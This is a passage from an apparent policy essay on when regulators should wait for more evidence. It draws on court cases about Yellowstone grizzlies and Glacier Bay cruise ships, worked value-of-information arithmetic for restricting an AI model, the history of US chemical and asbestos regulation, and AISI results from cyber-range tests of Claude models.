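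Vermeule agrees with the dissent. If the facts cannot be obtained and the law requires a decision, he would let an agency flip a coin, which at least has no political bias. He would also have judges accept an agency's choices about when to stop gathering information and what to do under uncertainty, because judges have no better way to make them. *Thin Rationality Review* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2016) extends the argument to agency decisions generally, because agencies never have enough time, information or money.

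Vermeule accepts that the regress does not always arise. If the mushroom pickers could buy an accurate map of the forest for a penny, it would be foolish to wander without one. They may know the map is worth a penny before reading it, because they know the mapmaker is reliable. Vermeule would therefore let judges order a study if the agency's own records show that the study could resolve the uncertainty cheaply. He illustrates the difference with two Ninth Circuit cases, one about bears and one about cruise ships.

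### The grizzlies of Yellowstone

The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the grizzly as threatened in 1975, when between 136 and 312 lived around Yellowstone. By 2006 there were more than 500, and in March 2007 the Service removed their protection.

But whitebark pine seeds, an important food for grizzlies, were becoming scarcer. The seeds are full of fat, and the bears eat large quantities of them before they hibernate. Beetles had been killing the trees for several years, and about a quarter of them had a disease called blister rust. The Service admitted that it could not predict how much of the pine would disappear or how the bears would respond, but it concluded that the loss was unlikely to endanger them.

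A conservation group sued and won in *Greater Yellowstone Coalition, Inc. v. Servheen* in November 2011. The Ninth Circuit held that before it could defer to the Service's decision, the Service had to explain why uncertainty about the pine favoured removing protection now "rather than, for example, more study".

Vermeule thinks this was a mistake. The Service didn't know how the bears would cope with a lasting loss of pine, and he assumes it had no worthwhile way to find out. If so, nobody could have given the reason the judges wanted. He also accuses the judges of favoring pessimism without saying so, since they treated the lack of evidence as a reason to keep protecting the bears when it was equally a reason to stop.

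Vermeule's criticism is unconvincing because the evidence was not evenly balanced. The Service had not run out of reasons, but the ones it gave were poor. Studies had shown that more grizzlies die in years with few pine seeds, partly because they wander further for food and meet people. Females also have fewer cubs in those years. Vermeule himself mentions the well-documented link between pine loss and bear deaths. The Service replied that grizzlies can eat almost anything, but the judges pointed out that looking for other food was what got them killed. The Service also cited years of population growth, but the figures stopped in 2002, before the beetles had killed many trees. Finally, it compared Yellowstone with northern Montana, where grizzlies had thrived without the pine, even though it had argued elsewhere in the same decision that Yellowstone's bears were unusually dependent on it.

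The judges asked the Service for an explanation but did not order a study. It might have satisfied them by showing that a study would take too long or would probably be inconclusive.

A study was feasible. Government scientists began one in the spring of 2012, according to the Interagency Grizzly Bear Study Team's *Yellowstone Grizzly Bear Investigations 2013*. Van Manen's team reported in December 2013, before academic journals had finished reviewing all the underlying papers, because officials needed the findings. The team concluded that the decline of the pine had caused "no profound negative effects" (Koshmrl 2013, *Pine decline OK for grizzly*). The Interagency Grizzly Bear Study Team linked the population's slower growth more to crowding, which reduced cub survival, than to the loss of pine.

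This outcome partly supports each side. The Service's guess in 2007 seems to have been right, so the ruling may have prolonged a restriction that the bears did not need. But Vermeule had assumed that no worthwhile study was available, and scientists then completed one in less than two years. That is a long time in AI, but in this case the wait for better information did end.

The argument continued after the study ended. Experts told Koshmrl that questions remained, and Mattson, in *Food Fight*, dismissed the team's papers as designed to support the government. The Service removed the bears' protection again in 2017, and a judge restored it the following year for reasons unrelated to the pine. A regulator that waits for its critics to agree may therefore never act, even if every study it commissions finishes on time.

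### The cruise ships of Glacier Bay

In 1996 the National Park Service raised the summer limit on large cruise ships entering Glacier Bay, a national park in Alaska, by 30% from 107, and planned to raise it by as much as 72%. Its own assessment said that the ships would disturb humpback whales, sea lions and other animals, increase the risk of oil spills and cause more breaches of air quality standards, but described the size of almost every effect as "unknown". The Park Service still declared that the plan would have no significant impact, which excused it from preparing a full environmental impact statement.

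The Park Service also promised to study the effects of the additional cruise ships once they had arrived. A trial judge accepted this, reasoning that a modest increase could go ahead while scientists collected data. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Babbitt* (2001), where Judge Stephen Reinhardt wrote that the Park Service had the process "exactly backwards". Cruise ships had been visiting for decades, so scientists could study the existing traffic and estimate the effects of more ships without any new scientific discoveries. The appeals court ordered a full environmental impact statement and told the trial court to return traffic to its earlier level in the meantime.

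Vermeule accepts the result but not all the reasoning. The judges said that an agency must prepare a full statement "where uncertainty may be resolved by further collection of data". He objects that more data might always help, so this principle would require endless study. He supports the order only because, in his view, the Park Service's records proved that cheap studies were available.

The opinion doesn't state what the studies would cost, and says only that the information "may" be obtainable. The best evidence that the studies were worth doing is that the Park Service intended to do them anyway. But the Fish and Wildlife Service also intended to keep monitoring Yellowstone's bears and their food. Both agencies wanted to act first and study later, so the two cases are more alike than Vermeule suggests.

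The two cases differ more clearly in what the agency could have learned from a study before it acted. The Park Service could learn about the effects of ships by studying the ships already there. The Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to know how bears would respond to a loss of pine that was still under way, so some of the evidence did not yet exist. An AI regulator will face both situations. A laboratory can test today whether a model writes working attack software, but nobody can fully observe what criminals will do with the model until they have it.

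The Park Service eventually completed its study and announced in *Glacier Bay Vessel Plan Final EIS Released* that the number of cruise ships could increase after all. As with the bears, more research did not support the position of the people who had demanded it, although they could not have known that in advance.

### Reasons for stopping

American law has since moved towards Vermeule's position, at least in environmental cases. On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for a federal board that had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). An appeals court had faulted the board for not studying the effects of other projects that the railway might encourage. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges not to "micromanage" an agency's choices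 about its environmental studies if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Those choices include the "depth and breadth of its inquiry", as quoted in the National Law Review.

Conservationists would probably find it harder to win the Glacier Bay case today, after the Supreme Court's Seven County ruling. But that ruling still requires an agency's choices to be reasonable, so an agency could not decide by coin flip. The ruling may also be less dependable for agencies than it looks. Glicksman, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, points out that the Court has recently been hostile to agencies in other areas and has always read the National Environmental Policy Act narrowly.

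Judges can respect an agency's decision to stop gathering information and still require it to give reasons. An agency could say what studies it considered, how long they would take, and what it would do given each possible result. This is much easier than calculating the ideal amount of research, and it makes it harder for an agency to hide a political decision behind scientific uncertainty. Vermeule replies that agencies can lie about anything, and that judges already have ways of catching them. But judges do this mostly by asking for reasons and checking whether those reasons fit the evidence, as the Ninth Circuit did in the grizzly case.

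*Murphy on Vermeule on Rationally Arbitrary Decisionmaking*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, partly accepts Vermeule's argument. Its author thinks the argument is stronger if the agency openly explains why it can't resolve the uncertainty. He also wonders whether Congress should make the arbitrary choice instead, and whether arbitrary decisions are more acceptable when they increase people's freedom than when they restrict it. That last idea would favour AI developers over their regulators. But as the author admits, it is hard to say which decision increases freedom when several groups are affected. Patients of a hospital that hackers have shut down, for example, might not agree that leaving developers unregulated increased freedom.

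### Working through the example

An agency can get most of the reasons it needs from fairly simple arithmetic. Suppose the regulator in the running example estimates from the predecessor's results and the developer's report that there is a 20% chance the new model can give serious help with cyberattacks. If it can and stays unrestricted, it will cause losses of $100 million a year. If it can't, leaving it unrestricted causes no loss. A restriction costs $10 million a year whether or not the model is dangerous, mostly because honest customers lose a useful tool. These figures are invented to show what the decision depends on.

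Without a test, leaving the model alone has an expected loss of 20% of 100, or 20 a year. Restricting it has a loss of 10. If the regulator has to decide today, it should restrict the model.

Suppose the laboratory's test detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the models that don't (its specificity). Imagine 100 models like this one, of which 20 have the capability. The test would flag 16 of those 20 and miss four. It would also wrongly flag eight of the other 80 and clear 72.

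The regulator would restrict the 24 flagged models, at a cost of 10 each, and leave the other 76 alone. Four of those 76 would each cause losses of 100. The total for all 100 models is 240 plus 400, or 6.4 per model. An instant, free test would reduce the expected loss from 10 to 6.4. Economists call the difference, here 3.6 a year, the value of information.

The test can increase doubt, whereas the halving example assumed that doubt falls steadily. Before the test, a regulator who called the model harmless would have a 20% chance of being wrong. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 16 in 24, or 67%, so a regulator who calls it dangerous has a 33% chance of being wrong. The regulator is less certain than before but can serve the public better, because it has a much stronger reason to restrict the model. Averaged over both possible test results, the chance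 of being wrong falls from 20% to 12%.

#### How long to wait

The test takes time, and the model may cause harm while the regulator waits. If the regulator leaves it unrestricted, the expected loss runs at 20 a year until the results arrive and at 6.4 a year afterwards. Over one year, with *t* as the fraction of the year that the test takes, waiting is better than restricting the model for the whole year only if

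20*t* + 6.4(1 − *t*) < 10.

This is true if *t* is below about 0.26 years, or just under 14 weeks. A three-month test barely qualifies, with an expected loss of 9.8, compared with 10 for restricting the model without the test. If the laboratory ran two weeks late, the regulator would have done better to restrict the model without waiting.

The regulator would do better still to restrict the model during the test and lift the restriction if the test finds nothing. The loss during the test is then 10 a year rather than 20, and the total for the year is 7.3. If lifting the restriction costs nothing, this beats a year-long restriction whenever the results arrive before the year is over, so the 14-week limit no longer applies.

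The table gives the expected loss over one year if the test takes three months. The last column repeats the calculation for a model with only a 5% chance of being dangerous.

| What the regulator does | 20% chance of the capability | 5% chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Never restricts or tests | 20 | 5 |
| Restricts all year without testing | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the model unrestricted, tests, then decides | 9.8 | 3.0 |
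| Restricts the model, tests, then decides | 7.3 | 4.3 |

If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, people who demand new evidence first are right. Restricting it immediately would do more harm than it prevented, so the regulator should leave it unrestricted until the laboratory reports its test results. The test is worth running because a flagged model would have about a 30% chance of being dangerous, which is high enough to justify a restriction.

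The regulator should restrict the model during the test only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10%, because the restriction does a tenth as much harm as a dangerous model would. A less harmful restriction, such as limiting only the model's hacking abilities, would lower that threshold, and a complete ban would raise it. Much of the disagreement between people who want to act now and people who want more evidence may be about whether a particular danger is above such a threshold.

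The 14-week limit on waiting with the model unrestricted assumes a one-year horizon. If the developer will replace the model after six months, the regulator has less time to benefit from the results, and the limit falls to seven weeks. The three-month test is then no longer worth waiting for unless the model is restricted in the meantime. Rapid model changes therefore make an unrestricted wait harder to justify, even if the test is accurate.

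#### When a test is worthless

A poor test can be useless to the regulator even if it is free and instant. Suppose its sensitivity is only 60%. Out of the same 100 models, it would miss eight dangerous ones and clear 72 harmless ones. A cleared model would still have an 8 in 80, or 10%, chance of being dangerous, so leaving it alone would be no better than restricting it. If the sensitivity were below 60%, the regulator should restrict the model whatever the test finds.

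An agency could reasonably decline to commission a test by explaining that the laboratory would have too little access to the model to find most dangerous capabilities, so finding none would not justify lifting the restriction on the model. A developer that wanted the restriction lifted would then have a reason to give the laboratory better access.

### Knowing when to stop

The same arithmetic limits the regress. A perfect test would flag all 20 dangerous models and clear all 80 harmless ones, reducing the expected loss from 10 a year to 2. The regulator therefore knows that no study could save more than 8 a year, without first researching how useful more research would be. If the model stays unrestricted in the meantime, even a perfect test is not worth waiting more than about 23 weeks for. A regulator can use this limit to reject a proposal for a two-year study without knowing how good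 the study would be.

The regulator can also tell when to stop repeating a test. Suppose the laboratory flags the model, which raises the chance of danger to 67%. If a second test of the same quality found nothing, the chance would fall to 31%, still well above the 10% threshold, so the second test alone could not change the decision. Two clean results would lower the chance to 9%, but this is so close to the threshold that the regulator would gain almost nothing by changing its decision. It can reasonably stop after the first test.

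If the first test finds nothing, a second is more useful. The chance of danger has fallen to about 5%, but a second test that flagged the model would raise it to 31%. If the second also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%, and a third test alone could not raise it above 10%. So this regulator might reasonably order one or two tests, but not an endless series.

This assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If both laboratories use the same tasks and give the model the same inadequate tools, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed, so its clean result will add little evidence. A regulator that wants a second opinion should therefore pay for a different method rather than a repeat.

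Vermeule could reply that the regulator had no basis for starting from 20%. If nobody can attach a probability to the danger, all these calculations rest on a guess. This is his best argument, but the regulator often needs much less than a precise figure. If the reasonable estimates run from 15% to 60%, they are all above 10% and support the same interim restriction.

Even a regulator that refuses to use probabilities has to balance the best case against the worst. Vermeule describes a standard method that weights the two cases according to the decision maker's optimism. In the example, leaving the model alone leads to a loss of 100 at worst and zero at best, while restricting it leads to a loss of 10 either way. The regulator should restrict the model unless it gives the worst case a weight below 10%. Vermeule is right that no theory determines the weight, but an agency can explain that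 only an extreme optimist would choose differently, and a court can check that explanation.

When reasonable estimates run from 2% to 40%, the regulator can't reliably calculate whether more information is worth waiting for, and may need a stopping rule that does not depend on probabilities. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Value of Information* suggests that the precautionary principle is one. On this reading, once officials have identified a specific threat of serious or irreversible damage, they should take cost-effective measures to prevent it rather than wait for more information. The same piece adds that deciding frees officials to work on other problems, a benefit the calculation above leaves out. For example, a small AI office that spends six months on one model will neglect several others.

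The precautionary rule is simple, but it leaves officials to argue about what counts as a threat. A deadline is cruder but harder to evade. If a law requires the regulator to decide within 90 days on the evidence it has, nobody needs to work out whether waiting longer would be worthwhile. The deadline will sometimes be too short or too long, but the legislature will have made that arbitrary choice openly, before anyone knew which company it would help.

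### Mistakes that nobody can undo

We have assumed so far that the regulator can restrict the model later if it was too lenient, and lift the restriction if it was too strict. Often it can do only one of these.

Suppose the developer plans to publish the model's weights tomorrow. If it does, no later restriction will work, so the expected loss is 20 for the year whatever the laboratory finds. The test then has no value to the regulator, which can't act on the result. If the regulator delays publication for the three months of the test, the expected loss is 7.3, as in the table. The risk of irreversible harm therefore makes it more important to prevent that harm during the research, without making the research less valuable.

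The opposite holds if the regulator could never lift its restriction, because restricting the model during the test would then mean restricting it permanently. Over one year, leaving the model alone and waiting for the results would be slightly better, with a loss of 9.8 rather than 10. The advantage grows if the restriction and the model both last longer. Over five years, a permanent restriction would produce a loss of 50, compared with about 35 for waiting three months and then deciding. The argument about the option value of waiting is sound to this extent, and Vermeule accepts that this value increases as a decision becomes harder to reverse.

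Most restrictions are somewhere in between. Lifting one might involve legal work, new approvals or winning back customers. In the one-year example, restricting the model during a three-month test remains the best choice as long as lifting the restriction costs less than about 3.3, or a third of what the restriction costs in a year. Above that, the regulator should leave the model unrestricted during the test. Officials who want to restrict first can therefore strengthen their case by making the restriction easy to lift, for instance by writing down in advance what result would end it.

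Regulators should be equally sceptical of a promise to restrict a model later if it turns out to be dangerous. The Fish and Wildlife Service made a similar promise about the grizzlies: scientists would watch the bears and could recommend renewed protection if their numbers fell. The Ninth Circuit was not satisfied, because the plan did not say how far the pine had to decline to trigger a response, or what that response would be. The judges had a point, because a decision is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake in time to correct it, and the scientists would need years to notice that the population had stopped growing.

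If publication can't be undone and the restriction can't be lifted, no test can help, because the regulator has to make its only decision before the results arrive. It should restrict the model if the chance of danger is 20%, since the loss is then 10 a year instead of 20, and let the developer publish if the chance is 5%.

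## What delay and early action have cost in past regulation

Past regulation offers some patchy evidence on whether regulators more often wait too long or act too soon. Invented figures can't show this, though they can show when a test is worth waiting for. Governments have ignored real dangers for decades, and they have also restricted things that turned out not to need restricting. Much of the best evidence on delay concerns chemicals.

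### Chemicals that nobody tested

Until 1976, American companies could generally sell an industrial chemical without government review. The Toxic Substances Control Act then allowed the EPA to order tests of chemicals and restrict those that posed an "unreasonable risk". But about 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and the Act did not make manufacturers test them.

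To require a test of a chemical, the EPA had to write a regulation. It first had to find that the existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". The agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could order a test for it.

Stephenson (2006), in *Chemical Regulation*, testified for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the EPA could still order tests without evidence of harm if it showed that companies made a lot of the chemical and that people or the environment might be substantially exposed to it. But the agency first had to write a regulation, which officials said took between two and ten years. Industry representatives replied that the Act gave the EPA enough power, since it could at least have demanded the data that companies already held. Officials thought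 this inefficient, because they would have needed one regulation to get the existing data and another to order new tests.

Fourteen years after the Act passed, the EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990). A follow-up, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991), found that the agency had received results for 22 chemicals and assessed 13, three of which it considered dangerous. By 2006 it had ordered tests of fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. The agency increased its efforts from 2009, but GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a later testimony with the same title as Stephenson's, reported only 34 more chemicals that companies had to test. Each regulation requiring tests took three to five years, and companies then needed at least two more years to do the testing.

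These figures show that the EPA learned little, but they don't measure how many people were hurt as a result. Some of the untested chemicals were surely harmless, and after 1998 companies volunteered data on many of the most widely used ones. Nobody can say how many of the rest were dangerous, because nobody ran the necessary tests.

The EPA did much more about new chemicals. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before it began making one and submit any test data it had, but it did not have to run any tests, and most companies didn't. The EPA therefore estimated a new chemical's danger from the known effects of similar molecules, although Stephenson warned that these estimates were not always accurate. Its reviews still led to action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals, compared with the five old chemicals or groups of chemicals.

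The science was no better for new chemicals than for old ones, but the Act let the EPA restrict a new chemical that might be dangerous until there was enough information to judge it. Trade law allows provisional measures of this kind. To restrict an old chemical, the agency had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. New chemicals were also easier to restrict because no customer relied on them yet.

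### The asbestos ban

The EPA knew far more about asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, than about most chemicals. It announced in 1979 that it might restrict asbestos, and a panel then reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in stages, estimating that this would save between 148 and 202 lives over 13 years at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Companies sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

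The judges accepted that asbestos kills people. But they objected that the Act told the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the agency had compared only existing regulation and a ban. They said it should have calculated the costs and benefits of the mildest option, such as warning labels, and then of each stronger option until it found an adequate one. The EPA therefore needed several more analyses after ten years of work on a known carcinogen.

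Some of the court's other criticisms were fair. The EPA expected its ban on asbestos pipes to save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million per life. It defended this cost by pointing to lives the ban would save after 2000, which it had chosen not to count. Brakes mattered more, because they accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the agency hoped to prevent. A study the EPA had commissioned warned that asbestos-free replacements might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes. The agency had not estimated how many people might die in crashes, or from cancers caused by the substitute materials.

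The court said that the EPA did not have to find and test every substitute, but had to respond once somebody presented credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous. It is reasonable to require a regulator to answer such evidence without requiring it to commission any. The requirement to analyse every milder option did more than this duty to make bans impractical. A month later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), the court confirmed that the least important part of the ban still stood, which covered products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the EPA issued it.

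Rothschild (2024) writes that after this defeat, the agency stopped using the Act to prohibit chemicals. That may have done more harm than losing the asbestos ban, because lawsuits and better substitutes drove most asbestos out of the American market anyway. Annual use fell by more than 99% between 1973 and the early 2020s. Chemicals whose victims did not know what had made them ill faced no comparable pressure.

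#### The 2016 amendments

Congress rewrote the Act in 2016 and deleted the words "least burdensome." The EPA may now consider the cost of restricting a chemical only when it chooses a restriction, not when it decides whether the chemical is dangerous. It can order a test without writing a regulation or first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone sells it, and it has deadlines for reviewing old ones.

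In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos companies still imported. Its first attempt to ban asbestos had begun 45 years earlier. Companies challenged the new ban in the Fifth Circuit too, and the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024) cited the court's 1991 ruling.

The amendments removed the legal obstacle to testing, but the EPA still lacked the staff to keep up. It has missed most of its deadlines for both new and old chemicals, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), which attributes the delays partly to poor workforce planning.

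### The rockfish of Puget Sound

Acting early can also be a mistake. In 2007 a resident of Olympia, Washington, asked the government to protect five species of rockfish in Puget Sound, an inlet on the Pacific coast. Rockfish mature slowly, and some live for more than a century, so a population takes a long time to recover from overfishing. The same species also lived along the open coast, where some were more common, so the fish in the Sound could qualify for protection only if they formed a distinct population.

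No study had compared the genes of the five rockfish species inside and outside Puget Sound, so nobody knew whether the Sound had distinct populations of them (Kelly, Levin and Lee, 2017, *Science, Policy, and Data-Driven Decisions in a Data Vacuum*). The National Marine Fisheries Service could have cited the lack of evidence and rejected the petition to protect them, as it had rejected an earlier one from the same man. Instead, its scientists looked at three related species that had been studied genetically, the brown, copper and quillback rockfish. All three had distinct populations in the Sound. Because the five species had similar habits and lived in the same waters, the scientists reasoned that they probably had distinct populations there too. In 2010 the Service declared the yelloweye and canary rockfish threatened and the bocaccio endangered, but decided that the other two species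 were not at risk.

The Service then checked its own decision, although no law required it to collect new data. In 2014 and 2015 its scientists worked with state officials and local anglers, who made 74 fishing trips to collect samples. NOAA's *Endangered and Threatened Species* (2017), a rule issued by the Service's parent agency, reports what the genetic tests found:

| Species | What the genetic tests found | What the Service did |
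|---|---|---|
| Yelloweye rockfish | The fish in the Sound differed from those on the coast | Kept the protection and extended its boundary northwards |
| Canary rockfish | No difference | Ended the protection in March 2017 |
| Bocaccio | Only two samples from the protected area, too few to tell | Kept the protection |

The inference from related species was therefore right about the yelloweye and wrong about the canary rockfish, and nobody knows whether it was right about the bocaccio. The yelloweye and bocaccio are still protected and remain in trouble. NOAA Fisheries' *5-Year Review Finds Yelloweye Rockfish and Bocaccio Need Continued Protection* (2024) reports that the yelloweye population is growing and has nearly met its first recovery targets. Bocaccio are so rare that people have recorded only 15 sightings since 1987, and a survey caught three in more than 1,000 hours of fishing for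 them.

The mistake about the canary rockfish lasted almost seven years but seems to have done little harm. The agency told Courthouse News that fishing rules were unlikely to change when the protection ended, because the rules also benefited other rockfish. If the agency had waited for genetic data, the yelloweye would have gone without federal protection for several more years. That delay might have harmed the population, since losing even a few slow-breeding fish can set it back.

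Kelly and colleagues contrast this with the Palouse giant earthworm, a rare species from the north-western United States. In 2007 the Fish and Wildlife Service refused to consider protecting it, partly because nobody knew where it lived, and the courts upheld the refusal. Such a refusal avoids needless protection but risks losing a species that nobody has studied. Kelly and colleagues cite an advocacy group's count of 42 species that went extinct while waiting for protection, though scientists dispute some of these cases.

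Kelly and colleagues conclude that delay is rational only if new information is likely to arrive in time to help with the decision. That seems right, and it explains why they approve of what the Service did. But one of them, Phillip Levin, co-chaired the scientific team whose findings the Service relied on. The case was also unusually easy, because state rules had already limited commercial fishing in the Sound and so few people had a reason to sue.

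### Collecting the mistakes

Single cases can't show which error is more common. *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, is the most ambitious attempt to learn from many. The first volume, from 2001, has 14 case studies on subjects such as asbestos, X-rays, overfishing and mad cow disease. Each examines when somebody first gave a credible warning, what the authorities did about it, what that cost, and what others could learn. The second volume, from 2013, adds about 20 more, including one on tobacco, whose makers deliberately spread doubt about the science.

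The delays were often very long. A British factory inspector reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common type of asbestos in 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The first volume also cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link between asbestos and the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have reduced the number of victims by about 34,000 and saved €19 billion in clean-up and compensation.

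This is strong evidence that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but it doesn't show how often early warnings are right. Suppose scientists give 100 early warnings and 20 prove correct. An editor who compiles a book of warnings that governments ignored, and later regretted ignoring, will choose only from those 20, so every warning in the book will be correct even though 80 of the original 100 were wrong.

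The editors recognized this problem and looked for false alarms to include. They invited industry representatives to suggest some and considered a published list of about 25 supposed examples, but decided that none was suitable. Industry had a strong incentive to supply a good example, so the lack of one is some evidence that clear false alarms are rare, though it is weaker evidence because the editors themselves judged which examples were suitable.

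Steffen Foss Hansen and two colleagues looked for false alarms more systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts for claims that a government had regulated a minor or nonexistent risk, then examined the 88 they found. In many cases the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. In others, no government had regulated the supposed risk, or the critics had considered only one of several possible harms. Some were really complaints that a regulation had created a new risk while reducing an old one.

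Only four of the 88 cases turned out to be genuine false alarms. They concerned a maize disease, food irradiation, the sweetener saccharin, and the 1976 swine flu. In the swine flu case, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine was linked to several hundred cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

Hansen and his colleagues found that four of 88 accusations of regulatory overreaction held up. This shows that critics' lists of overreactions are unreliable, which is useful to know when a lobbyist cites one. But it does not show what share of precautionary rules were needless. If governments had adopted 1,000 such rules and 300 were needless, critics might still have complained about the wrong ones. The evidence is therefore too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that the fear of false alarms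 is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

A needless restriction is also harder to discover than a missed danger. People who fall ill from a chemical may sue, and doctors may notice a pattern. If a government bans a harmless product, its makers move on and few people will pay to study it again. The canary rockfish case is documented as a mistake only because the Service went back and checked. Both collections therefore probably undercount needless action, though nobody knows by how much.

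### Is analysis paralysis real?

American lawyers have a related complaint, known as ossification. They say agencies now have to do so much analysis, answer so many comments and prepare for so many lawsuits that they struggle to make rules at all. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the recent example of the EPA, which took three years to change the limit on fine particles in the air, a single number, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation. But the limit affects the health of millions of people and the costs of thousands of businesses, so the three years do not prove that anything went wrong.

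*The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) compares two ways of setting limits on toxic substances. In the 1970s, Congress told agencies to base limits on the level that science showed to be safe. By 1987, they had set fewer than 15% of the limits needed, judging by a congressional office's list of significant candidates for regulation. Congress later let agencies base some limits on what the best pollution controls could achieve, and they set about three times as many limits this way in the same length of time. Wagner blames the difference partly on agencies presenting policy choices as scientific findings, which left experts arguing about questions that science could not answer.

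This is good evidence that the question an agency must answer under a law can slow it down. It doesn't show that the faster limits were better, and Wagner notes that many scholars wanted a more precise, scientific approach in the long run. A limit based on existing equipment may be too loose for a very dangerous substance and too strict for a mild one.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the complaint with much larger samples. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they used federal records of pending rules to see whether extra procedures, such as White House review, slowed agencies down. They found little sign of it, and some procedures were associated with faster completion. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) looked at the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, when courts and Congress added many requirements. The department kept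 issuing large numbers of rules, most of them fairly quickly.

The law professor Richard Pierce replied that ossification had always been a claim about the small share of rules that are costly and controversial. A few dozen rules that took ten years can go unnoticed among thousands of routine ones. The Yackees' method also misses rules that an agency never started because it expected to lose in court. The chemical bans that the EPA did not write after 1991, for example, would not have appeared in the data as delays.

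Data on one agency support Pierce. The GAO reported in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that OSHA, the agency that lost the benzene case, took more than seven years on average to issue a safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. OSHA must support its standards with more evidence than most agencies need, but it also changed its priorities often, and those changes have little to do with analysis.

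Both sides are probably right about different rules. Most American rulemaking is not paralysed, so a demand for evidence does not necessarily stop a regulator from acting. But agencies have come close to paralysis where a law required them to prove a risk scientifically before acting and courts examined the proof closely. A law that required an AI regulator to prove a model was dangerous before restricting it would be a law of this kind.

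### What carries over to AI

The history of the Toxic Substances Control Act supports Casper and colleagues' complaint that demanding evidence of a risk before acting can make that evidence harder to get. AI regulators have one advantage, because the leading AI developers usually test their models before release, whereas chemical companies had often run no tests.

The rockfish scientists and the EPA's chemists both judged something untested by its relatives, and the regulator in the running example would do the same if it judged the new model by its predecessor. The inference about canary rockfish was reasonable but wrong, so a regulator that relies on this kind of inference should check it later. The regulator should also ask what people will use instead of a restricted model. If customers move to one with weaker safeguards, the restriction could do more harm than good, as the ban on asbestos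 brakes might have done.

Even slow studies of asbestos remained useful because the mineral was the same in 1989 as in 1898, but an AI model may be obsolete before an agency finishes a two-year rulemaking. Procedures as slow as those for old chemicals would therefore be useless for AI. However, tests of a model can take weeks or months rather than years, so by the standard that Kelly and colleagues propose, a short delay will be rational more often than it was for rockfish. People may also notice a cyberattack within days, whereas asbestos diseases take decades to appear. Early detection makes a mistake easier to correct, unless the developer has already published the model's weights.

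A needless restriction on AI may well be more disruptive than the one on canary rockfish, because the fishing rules would have been much the same without it. Anthropic's customers lost two models at once in June 2026. The record on chemicals, food and disease also can't be used to estimate reliably how often warnings about AI will prove right, since it doesn't support a reliable estimate even for warnings about chemicals.

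After the Service protected the rockfish, it checked whether the decision was right. The scientists had to win a competitive grant to do this, and without it the canary rockfish might still be on the list. A legislature could include the same kind of check in an AI law and set aside money for it on the day a restriction begins.

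## How good the evidence on dangerous AI capabilities is, and how long it lasts

Scientists who rechecked the rockfish of Puget Sound caught the same species that the government had protected four years earlier. A regulator that rechecks an AI model after four years, or even one, will probably find that the developer has replaced it. Even so, newer test results aren't always better evidence than older ones. On hacking ability, where the public record is unusually detailed, some old results are still reliable and some new ones are misleading.

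### Breaking into two simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for attackers to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small company with weak defences. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, compares several models on this range. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. The company's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts. That checkpoint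 also finished three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had never completed.

A regulator that relied on the April figures in May would have underestimated a model whose name had not changed. With only ten attempts, though, luck alone would produce a gap this large in the newer version's favour almost one time in five if the two versions were equally good. The success on Cooling Tower makes luck a less likely explanation. Still, anyone who uses such a result needs to know which version the testers had and how many attempts it made.

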